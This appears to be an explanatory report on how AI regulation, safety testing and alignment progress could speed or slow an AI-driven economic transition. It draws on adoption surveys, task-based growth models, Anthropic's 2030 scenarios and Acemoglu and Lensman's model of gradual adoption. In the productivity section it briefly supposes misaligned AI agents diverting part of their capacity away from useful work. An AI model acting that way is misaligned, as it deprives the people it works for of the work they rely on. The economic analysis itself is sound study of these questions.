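# How AI regulation and alignment progress could change the pace of an AI-driven economic transition

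## How AI reaches the economy and where rules and safety work come in

An AI-driven economic transition is the move to an economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) does a large share of the work, along with the resulting changes in growth, jobs and sectors. Forecasters disagree about how large it will be. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Anton Shenk, 2026) compares projections in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. Forecasters also disagree about timing, and some of that disagreement is about whether laws will hold AI models back and whether companies can make the models behave as intended.

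Economists usually class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The usual earlier examples are steam power, electricity and computers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI meets all three conditions, and that its largest effects may come from the inventions it prompts. This affects timing, because a better model raises output only after other people have built something with it and changed how they work.

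Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a propensity, separate from capability. A model may be able to do a task as asked and still tend to do something else. Safety research is a wider term that includes alignment, testing, and the study of what happens inside a model.

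### The chain from capability to output

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the products companies make with them, and adoption and diffusion through the economy. They see "speed limits at each stage". Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example from programming: language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals making simple apps with it are the early adopters. It is easier to see where rules and safety work come in if the process is divided into five stages: development, release, adoption by firms, reorganisation of work, and measured productivity.

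AI development needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. Limits on training change this division. One option, which Gan takes from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building stronger models. An unregulated company in Gan's scenario spends half its compute on building them. Alignment work uses the same chips, so doing more of it can slow development of the next model. Some people want this trade-off, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has argued for slowing capability gains to allow more time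 for safety work.

Release means making a trained model available for others to use or build on. The obvious rule at this stage is to require a test before release. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could then block models that posed unacceptable risks, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can block an aircraft. Poor alignment could hold a model back by making it fail the loss-of-control test, so better alignment would help models reach release. Tests can also change the terms of a release without stopping it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the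 models would help novices make biological weapons. Those tests concerned misuse more than alignment, but alignment tests could affect release in the same way.

Adoption is slightly easier to measure than the other links. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and the share rose to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Alex Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then widened its question to cover any business function. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to data charted by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it had reached about 41 percent, as Simon Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super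 Intelligence”*. Individuals adopted AI sooner than firms did, with nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 reporting that they used AI tools by late 2024, according to Fruits and Stout (2026) in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*.

Sector licensing can slow adoption. According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and a laboratory that uses AI to find candidates faster still has to go through that process. Alignment affects adoption through buyers' confidence in how a model will behave. A bank that cannot predict what a model will do with its customers' accounts has good reason to delay using it.

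Firms can buy AI without changing how they work. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The larger gains tend to come after firms reorganise. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that productivity figures can be weak at first when a new general-purpose technology arrives, because firms must redesign their processes before the gains show. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarises their work.

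Liability law affects how far that redesign goes. If a firm must pay for an AI system's mistakes, it will probably keep a person checking the output, which uses up part of the time the system saves. A more reliable model can take over whole tasks with less supervision, so progress in alignment can raise output even if the model's raw capability doesn't change.

The last link, measured productivity, is output per hour worked. In the United States it rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, but this national figure does not isolate AI's contribution. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Permits for data centres affect this link as well as the start of the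 chain, because serving customers takes compute and the economy's output depends on how much AI work firms can buy. Alignment also affects it, because misaligned agents divert part of their capacity from useful work, as *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) assumes in its model.

The slowest link has the most influence on the pace of the transition, but people disagree about which link that is. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most about 0.55 percent over ten years. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since revised) reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu conceded that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected but maintained that adoption in production was still slow. People who expect rapid diffusion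 reply that future systems may solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, an argument that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts with the slower view. *AI and Future Growth* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if adoption is fast and capabilities expand.

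If firms need five years to absorb the models they already have, delaying the next model by six months may cost the economy very little, while a licensing rule that adds a year to adoption costs it a good deal.

The usual economic reason to interfere with any of these links is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a developer who may not bear the full harm that a technology does to wider society, or who stands to gain disproportionately if it goes well. In either case, the developer may expand the technology faster than society would choose. Waiting can reveal dangers before they become irreversible, but it also delays the gains.

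### Two meanings of "slower"

How much later and smaller AI's economic effects will be depends on the difference between level effects and growth effects, which public argument about AI often skips. A level effect shifts output once by a fixed percentage, while a growth effect changes how fast output rises, so the gap from where output would have been keeps widening. *The fiscal mix and output*, from Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), draws the same distinction and explains that a level effect alters growth only temporarily. *Tax Reform Affects The Level Of Economic Output*, from the Tax Policy Center, gives the example of a tax cut on investment income, which may leave output permanently higher even though growth returns to the rate it would have had without the cut.

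A hypothetical economy starts with output of 100 and grows 2 percent a year before AI and 4 percent a year after. If the government does nothing, 4 percent growth begins at once. If a control postpones AI by one year, the economy grows 2 percent that year and 4 percent a year from then on. If AI arrives on time but a permanent rule lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points, the economy grows 3.8 percent a year.

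| Years from the start | No control | One-year delay | Growth 0.2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.0 | 102.0 (1.9% below) | 103.8 (0.2% below) |
| 10 | 148.0 | 145.2 (1.9% below) | 145.2 (1.9% below) |
| 20 | 219.1 | 214.9 (1.9% below) | 210.8 (3.8% below) |
| 30 | 324.3 | 318.1 (1.9% below) | 306.1 (5.6% below) |

The delay multiplies every later year's output by 1.02/1.04, or about 0.981, a constant loss of roughly 2 percent. The permanent rule multiplies output by 1.038/1.04 again each year, so after *t* years the ratio is (1.038/1.04)<sup>*t*</sup>. The loss from the rule is about 0.2 percent after one year, matches the loss from the delay after about ten years, and is about twice as large after twenty.

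The gaps in the table can also be measured in time. The economy with the one-year delay is only about six months behind the economy with no control, because it kept growing at 2 percent during the delay. Under the permanent rule, the lag is also about six months after ten years, but it reaches nearly a year after twenty and keeps growing.

Both controls can be said to "slow the transition", but showing that a rule delays a model does not show that it lowers growth. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) does cite a 2020 estimate that regulatory restrictions took around 0.8 percent a year off growth between 1980 and 2012. If that estimate were right, the loss would compound to more than a fifth of output by the end of the period.

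The result depends on how much AI adds to growth. If AI added only 0.1 points, a year's delay would cost 0.1 percent of output. If it added 30 points, the same delay would cost 23 percent. The example also assumes that a year's delay at one end of the chain causes a full year's delay at the other, and that growth changes overnight. Neither is likely. It also leaves out any harm that the control prevents.

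### Three claims about rules and safety

One claim is that controls delay the economic gains from AI. A report by the American group Unleash Prosperity, covered by Fox Business in *AI could unleash ‘single greatest productivity revolution’ if Washington avoids overreach*, predicts one of the biggest productivity booms in the country's history. People who want strict tests for AI models can share part of this worry. Amodei, who would let the government block a dangerous model, fears that AI will produce more drug candidates than the approval system can handle. Evidence for the claim would have to show that AI arrived later or spread more slowly under a rule than it would have without one. The stronger version of the claim would require evidence of lasting damage to growth.

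Others hold that controls affect the direction and distribution of AI's gains more than their speed. In the working paper *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu argues that poorly regulated AI may increase inequality and fail to make workers more productive, while proper regulation can lead to growth and shared prosperity, according to Brookings' *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence*. On this view, total adoption could be much the same with or without a rule, but the rule would affect which sectors and workers AI reached first and who kept the proceeds.

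The remaining claim is that safety speeds adoption by increasing trust. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse, malfunctions and systemic disruption "can erode trust and impede adoption". The mechanism is plausible, but this statement alone does not establish how large the effect is. Buyers may care more about price, or may trust a model they shouldn't.

These claims can all be true of the same rule. A compulsory test might delay a model's release by three months, keep it out of some uses altogether, and lead hospitals to buy it a year sooner than they otherwise would. The pace of the transition depends on the net effect, which will differ between a rule on training and a rule on, say, medical software.

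### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, such as when the benefits of a delay outweigh the harms, but not whether the assumptions are true. A calibrated simulation puts numbers into a theory and gives a rough idea of how large the effects would be, but its results are only as reliable as its inputs. Gan takes the scenario's inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments instead of estimating them from data.

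Studies of past regulation come closest to isolating cause and effect, because researchers can sometimes compare firms or places under a rule with similar ones outside it. But most of these rules governed something other than frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and the companies that build them. Historical cases show a whole transition, including the decades of reorganisation that a short study would miss. There are few such transitions, though, and Yotzov and colleagues advise caution with historical analogies if AI changes work faster than anything before it.

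Observations of the AI industry since 2025 cover the right technology, but the record is short and rarely includes a comparable country or company without the rule being studied. The measurements also change. The Census Bureau changed the wording of its survey in November 2025, so its figures on business use of AI from before and after that date aren't directly comparable. It changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order, to ask about "Super Intelligence".

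Surveys can collect information that no statistic yet records, such as what a firm plans to do next year, but what people expect may not happen. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while American employees who were asked the same questions expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent.

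## Growth models: what sets the speed of the transition

Economists who model AI and growth usually treat the economy's output as the combined result of many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. In these models, the pace of the transition depends on how quickly tasks move from people to machines and on how much the tasks left to people limit total output.

### Tasks and weak links

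In an early model of this kind, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, automating more tasks always raises long-run growth. That doesn't fit the twentieth century, when American growth stayed fairly steady through decades of automation. To get closer to the record, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used a constant-elasticity formula:

*Y* = *A* × (∫ *X<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*ρ*</sup> *di*)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, with *ρ* < 0

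*Y* is total output, *A* is the general level of technology, and *X<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* that the economy performs. The integral adds up all the tasks. The number *ρ* determines how well one task can replace another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, the economy uses *σ* percent more of it relative to the other. A negative *ρ* means *σ* is below one, so cheap tasks are poor replacements for expensive ones.

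Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. If AI doubles the output of one task and the other stays the same, total output rises by a third. A tenfold increase in the first task raises total output by 82 percent, and even an unlimited increase only doubles it. The second task is a weak link, meaning a task that limits total output, however good the other tasks become, because it is hard to replace and improves slowly.

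Automation also changes prices. When an automated task gets cheaper, buyers don't increase their use of it enough to keep spending on it constant, so its share of the economy shrinks and spending shifts to the weak links. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. In the standard example, machines made farming far more productive, and its share of output fell. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent while workers still receive about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

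Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, worked out what this implies for AI. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If the tasks it now performs became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. If cognitive work worth a third of GDP became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, the value they prefer, and by half at 0.5. At 0.75, it would more than triple.

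Much therefore depends on a number that economists have not estimated precisely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, which comes from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and acknowledges that published estimates range from below one to above one. At one or above, weak links disappear from the formula and unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. That seems implausible for a whole economy, which is a reason to prefer a value below one, but it doesn't settle whether the value is 0.3 or 0.8.

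### What it costs to close a tenth of the economy to AI

Rules often restrict AI in particular sectors, and the weak-link formula gives a rough price for doing so. If tasks worth a share *s* of GDP become free and unlimited while the output of every other task stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

At an elasticity of one half, the exponent is one and the multiplier is 1/(1 − *s*). In a hypothetical economy where AI could make half of all tasks free, output would double. If rules kept AI out of a tenth of the economy, perhaps some parts of medicine and law, the free share would stay at 40 percent and output would rise by two thirds. Restricting AI in a tenth of the economy would therefore leave output a sixth below its potential, because the restricted tasks would be among the weak links.

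The cost changes a lot with the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Output if half of tasks are free | Output if 40 percent are free | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.24 times | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.67 times | 16.7% |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 4.63 times | 42.1% |

The output lost to a rule that limits automation depends on how far automation has gone. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and AI could automate only 10 percent of tasks, a rule blocking all of that automation would leave output 10 percent below its potential. If AI could automate 90 percent of tasks and the rule held it to 80 percent, output would be half its potential. The same restriction can therefore cause a small loss when a government adopts it and a much larger one later.

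The example keeps every worker on the same task, whereas Aghion and colleagues assume that people leave the automated tasks and spread across the remaining ones. Automating half the tasks then quadruples output, because the automated tasks no longer limit production and each remaining task has twice as many workers. Under this assumption, the same rule would reduce output by about 31 percent. Both versions exaggerate by treating AI as free and unlimited.

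These are all level effects, but a rule that kept people in the same tasks for decades could also lower growth. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 depended on automating new tasks. When they held the set of automated tasks at its 1950 extent but let machines and people keep improving at their historical rates, at least 87 percent of total factor productivity growth in the private business sector disappeared. Machines had been improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs, so most of the gain came from moving work from people to machines.

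For that estimate, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks American industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". When they assumed that automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum advantage of machines over people in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### When AI speeds up research

The restricted-sector example treats AI as a fixed technology. But AI can also do research, which may improve AI itself and other technologies. Growth economists represent research with a second formula, in which the growth rate of the stock of ideas, *A*, equals research effort divided by *A*<sup>1 − *φ*</sup>. The parameter *φ* measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. If *φ* is below one, each further 1% increase in *A* takes more research effort than the last.

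Aghion and colleagues applied the task model to research and found that the effect on growth depends on whether automation continues. If AI takes over some research tasks once and then stops, ideas come faster for a while, but the remaining human researchers limit progress and growth returns to its old rate. The economy ends up richer by a fixed percentage than it would have been otherwise. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, growth stays permanently higher, even if the number of researchers doesn't increase, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

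If AI takes over every research task, growth can explode. More output pays for more machines, the machines produce more ideas, and the ideas raise output again, with no human task left to slow the loop. If *φ* is also above zero, income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Physical limits would intervene long before then, so the result is best read as growth accelerating until the model stops being useful.

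Jones and Tonetti reduced the condition for an explosion to one number:

*Φ* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*) × (*θ*<sub>people</sub> + *s*/(1 − *s*) × *θ*<sub>machines</sub>)

The first part measures how many new ideas extra research produces, where *λ* is how fully extra research effort counts. In the second part, the *θ* terms measure how much those ideas improve people and machines at their tasks, and *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. Growth explodes if *Φ* is above one but settles at a steady rate if it is below one, because each round of the loop is then weaker than the last.

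One run of the model assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of American private business, with *Φ* at 0.95. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth. A second run assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with *Φ* at 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

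If some tasks always need a person, growth eventually slows. Jones and Tonetti simulated a version in which 3 percent of tasks do, and growth ended up near the rate at which people improve, which they put at half a percent a year. In the slower simulation, this makes no visible difference for 75 years. Whether machines will ever do the last few tasks therefore matters little for predicting growth in the 2030s.

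People who expect rapid change think even the faster simulation is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to the paper, puts the paper's fastest scenario at 13 percent growth by 2040 and predicts at least 30 percent, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between AI researchers and economists to how seriously economists take weak links. The two sides could agree on the formula and still disagree about the forecast, because the formula doesn't specify when AI will be able to do a particular task.

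The Stanford economist Charles Jones co-wrote the 2017 paper, the paper with Tonetti, and the scenarios with Korinek and colleagues, so the three works' agreement about weak links is not fully independent.

### Scenarios for 2030 from Anthropic's institute

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory built the most detailed recent model of the transition, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see the subject, although the paper presents its conclusions as the authors' own. The model covers the United States up to 2030 and sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

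The production part of the model divides each task into instances, such as one contract review. AI can help a worker with an instance or do it outright. It affects only cognitive occupations, which the authors define as management, professional, sales and office jobs and which employ 62.4 percent of American workers. Electricians, cooks and other workers feel its effects indirectly. To a first approximation, the gain in total factor productivity is

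0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, *m* is the share of human tasks that AI can affect, *d* is the share of those tasks' instances in which people actually use it, and *a* is the proportional saving on each instance, measured in logarithms. In the substantial scenario this comes to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by 2030. GDP rises by more than that, because AI also attracts investment in machines and computing.

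In the second part of the model, the economy spends a set share of GDP on research, so the research budget grows with GDP. The model's design keeps this effect small. A 5 percent rise in GDP would lift annual productivity growth from, say, 1.00 percent to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than without AI.

The third part follows workers month by month as they lose jobs and look for new ones. Cognitive workers' pay adjusts slowly when demand for them falls, so firms lay some of them off. Those workers can look for jobs in other occupations, but at a disadvantage, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In the modest scenario, an hour of searching outside their own group is 17 percent as effective as an hour inside it, which matches recent American data. The assumed figure is 8 percent in the substantial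 scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one.

All the scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, while their values for 2030 are assumptions. AI affects an estimated 14 percent of tasks, based on records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work. It is used in an estimated 10 percent of instances of those tasks. This second estimate is based on the Census Bureau's business surveys but is lower than the survey figures, because a firm that uses AI typically does so for only a few tasks. Multiplying the two estimates gives the share of human work that involved AI, about 1.4 percent.

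| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
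| New human tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
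| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months' worth of ordinary growth over four years. In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than at the height of the dot-com boom, and labour's share of income falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. American adults were also surveyed for the paper, and their median answers imply something close to the substantial scenario.

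In the extreme scenario, which has no precedent, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level. Workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive the whole increase in GDP. To keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level, the government would have to transfer around 9 percent of GDP to them, close to what it spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

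Whether workers mostly lose pay or lose jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust, which is hard to predict. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay falls by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay ends up slightly higher than it would without AI, but their unemployment rate reaches 24 percent. The model's starting labour share is also debatable. It uses a conventional 60 percent, while *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

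The growth rates also allow a rough estimate of what a delay would cost. If a rule pushed AI's whole path back by one year, the economy would start 2030 without the last year of extra growth, and GDP would be about 0.4 percent lower in the modest scenario, 3.3 percent lower in the substantial one and 12.5 percent lower in the extreme one. People may disagree about the cost of a pause because they assume different scenarios.

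The model leaves out advanced robots and any way for job losses to reduce spending and cause further layoffs, both of which could change the pace. For judging fast scenarios, its weakest point is how it handles research. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Korinek and colleagues don't model how that would happen, but include any such improvement in the productivity gains they assume. They call their research effects a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how far AI could speed up technological progress. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment.

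### Acemoglu's low estimate and Epoch AI's compute model

The modest scenario is close to a much-cited 2024 calculation by Daron Acemoglu, who added up the cost savings AI would bring, weighting each task by its share of spending. He arrived at the ten-year productivity gain of about half a percent described earlier, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti recount. The two results differ at least sevenfold, and the dispute was more about data than theory.

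Korinek and colleagues weight cost savings by the same method but get higher estimates, so the method doesn't always produce a low one. They estimate a productivity gain of 0.7 percent by 2030 with the modest scenario's inputs, already more than Acemoglu expected over a decade, and 13.4 percent with the extreme inputs. Acemoglu's 2024 figure now looks low as a forecast of what AI can do, given the later concession that AI agents had arrived early. The realised gain could still be small if AI is slow to be used in production, although some of the reviewers Anthropic consulted thought even the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data.

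Acemoglu's calculation and the Anthropic scenarios take AI's abilities as given. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, tried to explain them in *GATE* (2025). It combines a model of how compute produces more capable AI with a model of automation and a growth model in which investment responds to returns. Investment in compute enables AI to automate more work, and the extra output can then fund more compute. Adjustment costs limit how fast investment can expand.

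This makes *GATE* better suited to questions about chips and data centres. Korinek and colleagues don't distinguish compute from other capital, so their model can't show directly what happens if a government limits the compute used for training. *GATE* lets users explore the effects of such a limit, but it involves more steps that could be wrong. Korinek and colleagues place it among studies of growth accelerations that go well beyond ordinary forecasts.

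### Which numbers a rule or a safety advance would move

*GATE* is the only one of these models with policy as an explicit input. Its interactive version lets users combine policy interventions with different assumptions. Acemoglu's calculation has no policy term, and neither do the task models of Aghion and colleagues or Jones and Tonetti. Anthropic acknowledges that its scenarios leave out policy responses, and Brown notes that they also exclude opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI. Anyone who wants to include a rule in the other models must work out which number it would change.

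A limit on training would mainly lower the share of tasks that AI can do, while licensing and liability would lower the share adopted. The model by Korinek and colleagues always multiplies these two shares, so cutting either by a quarter lowers the productivity gain by about a quarter. The model therefore gives no general reason to think that rules on developers reduce the gain less than rules on users. The reduction depends on which share a rule lowers and by how much.

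A requirement to keep a person involved would turn some automation into assistance. If the saving on each task stayed the same, the first-order productivity gain wouldn't change, but its distribution would. By the paper's approximate formulas, cutting the automated share of AI use from 75 to 50 percent in the substantial scenario would lower GDP by about 1.2 percent and raise the average wage by about 0.7 percent. Assuming the same saving on each task is optimistic, because checking takes time. If checking used up much of the saving, both output and wages could fall.

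Limits on data centres could lower wages. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with capital much slower to expand. The GDP gain fell from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage went from 9.7 percent above its no-AI path to 9.2 percent below it. AI still took over the same tasks, but machines and computing were scarce, so their owners could charge more for them. This run tested an uncertain assumption, and a real limit on data centres would probably also reduce how much work AI took over, which would protect some wages.

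Progress in alignment would increase both AI adoption and the cost saving on each task. It would also increase the share of AI use that replaces workers, so it could lower labour's share of income even as it raises output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks limits the effect of all these changes, and neither regulation nor alignment would necessarily alter it.

The models differ most on the effect of rules that limit research feedback. In the Anthropic scenarios, limiting AI's use in research would barely slow the economy by 2030, because the scenarios include only weak research feedback. In a model where *Φ* is above one, the same limit could determine whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti's formula also suggests that a small change in *Φ* matters most when *Φ* is near one. With the population growing 1 percent a year, a *Φ* of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year,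 while 0.90 gives 9 percent. But their simulations approach those rates so slowly that the difference would matter little for planning over the next decade.

Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may not slow its dangers in the same way. Large gains require automating the vast majority of tasks (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*), but someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. An AI system that is superhuman at software but ordinary at everything else might add little to GDP and still let an attacker hack the financial system.

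## Models of when slower adoption is better

The growth models roughly estimate the losses from delaying AI, but they leave out any possible gains. Economists have modelled two such gains. Society may learn whether AI is harmful before it becomes hard to give up, and workers may have time to leave the jobs that AI takes over.

### Waiting for news of a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples for AI include mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster happens, the sectors that can switch back do so. Others are stuck with the new technology, as schools might be if they found out too late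 that chatbots harmed learning.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes it less likely that there will be one at all. A government that wanted the best outcome for society would let a sector switch once

*Q*<sub>new</sub> − *Q*<sub>old</sub> > *μλη* × [*Q*<sub>old</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>old</sub>) + (*δ* − 1) × *Q*<sub>new</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>new</sub>)]

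The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now, where *Q* is what it can produce with each technology. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. Here *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The brackets add the output from the old technology that a stuck sector would lose to the damage it would do in excess of its output. Damage is *δ* times the new technology's output, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g* is each technology's growth rate.

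The best path is gradual because potential damage differs between sectors. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and others follow as a disaster seems less likely. The path is also convex, meaning it starts slowly and speeds up. Each halving of *μ* roughly doubles the damage society can accept, so later halvings allow many more sectors to switch than early ones.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster is coming, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Applying their rule to these numbers gives the following path:

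| Years from the start | Chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The first sectors should switch to the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and to the slower one after about 18, because the faster one surpasses the old technology sooner. After that, the faster technology should spread more slowly, because damage grows with capability and because a year's delay loses a smaller share of future output, all of which a disaster threatens. One year's output is 1.4 percent of the discounted value of all future output with 2.6 percent growth, but only 0.2 percent with 3.8 percent growth.

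This result depends on damage being large and growing with capability. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the new technology's output there, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption. The same is true if damage is a fixed amount, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) showed in an earlier version of the paper. The assumption that damage grows with capability seems reasonable for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can break into more systems, but it is less obviously right for harms such as students losing practice at writing.

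The 40 to 60 years also depend on slow learning, because the model assumes a disaster would take twenty years on average to appear. If it took two years, all sectors should adopt the slower-improving technology in under 12 years instead of about 43. The model also requires growth below the discount rate, so with these numbers it can't be applied to the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP grows by 15 percent a year.

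### One tax or a rule for each sector

Firms bear only part of the damage they might do, so they adopt the new technology too early. A tax on its use could correct this if it equalled the expected damage that the firm doesn't bear. The right tax differs from sector to sector. It rises as the technology becomes more capable and falls with each year that passes without a disaster. It eventually falls to zero only if *λ* is higher than the technology's growth rate.

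A single tax for all sectors would delay adoption but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The platforms might therefore adopt first, even though they should adopt last. A tax high enough to delay them would also delay, say, a warehouse whose use of AI endangers nobody. A single tax gives the best result only when the sectors that could do the most damage to society also have the most to lose themselves.

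If separate taxes are impractical, a government could let low-damage sectors choose freely whether to adopt AI and make the others wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. They prove that, in their model, some sandbox always does better than no regulation, and that adding a single tax improves the outcome further. The regulator still has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

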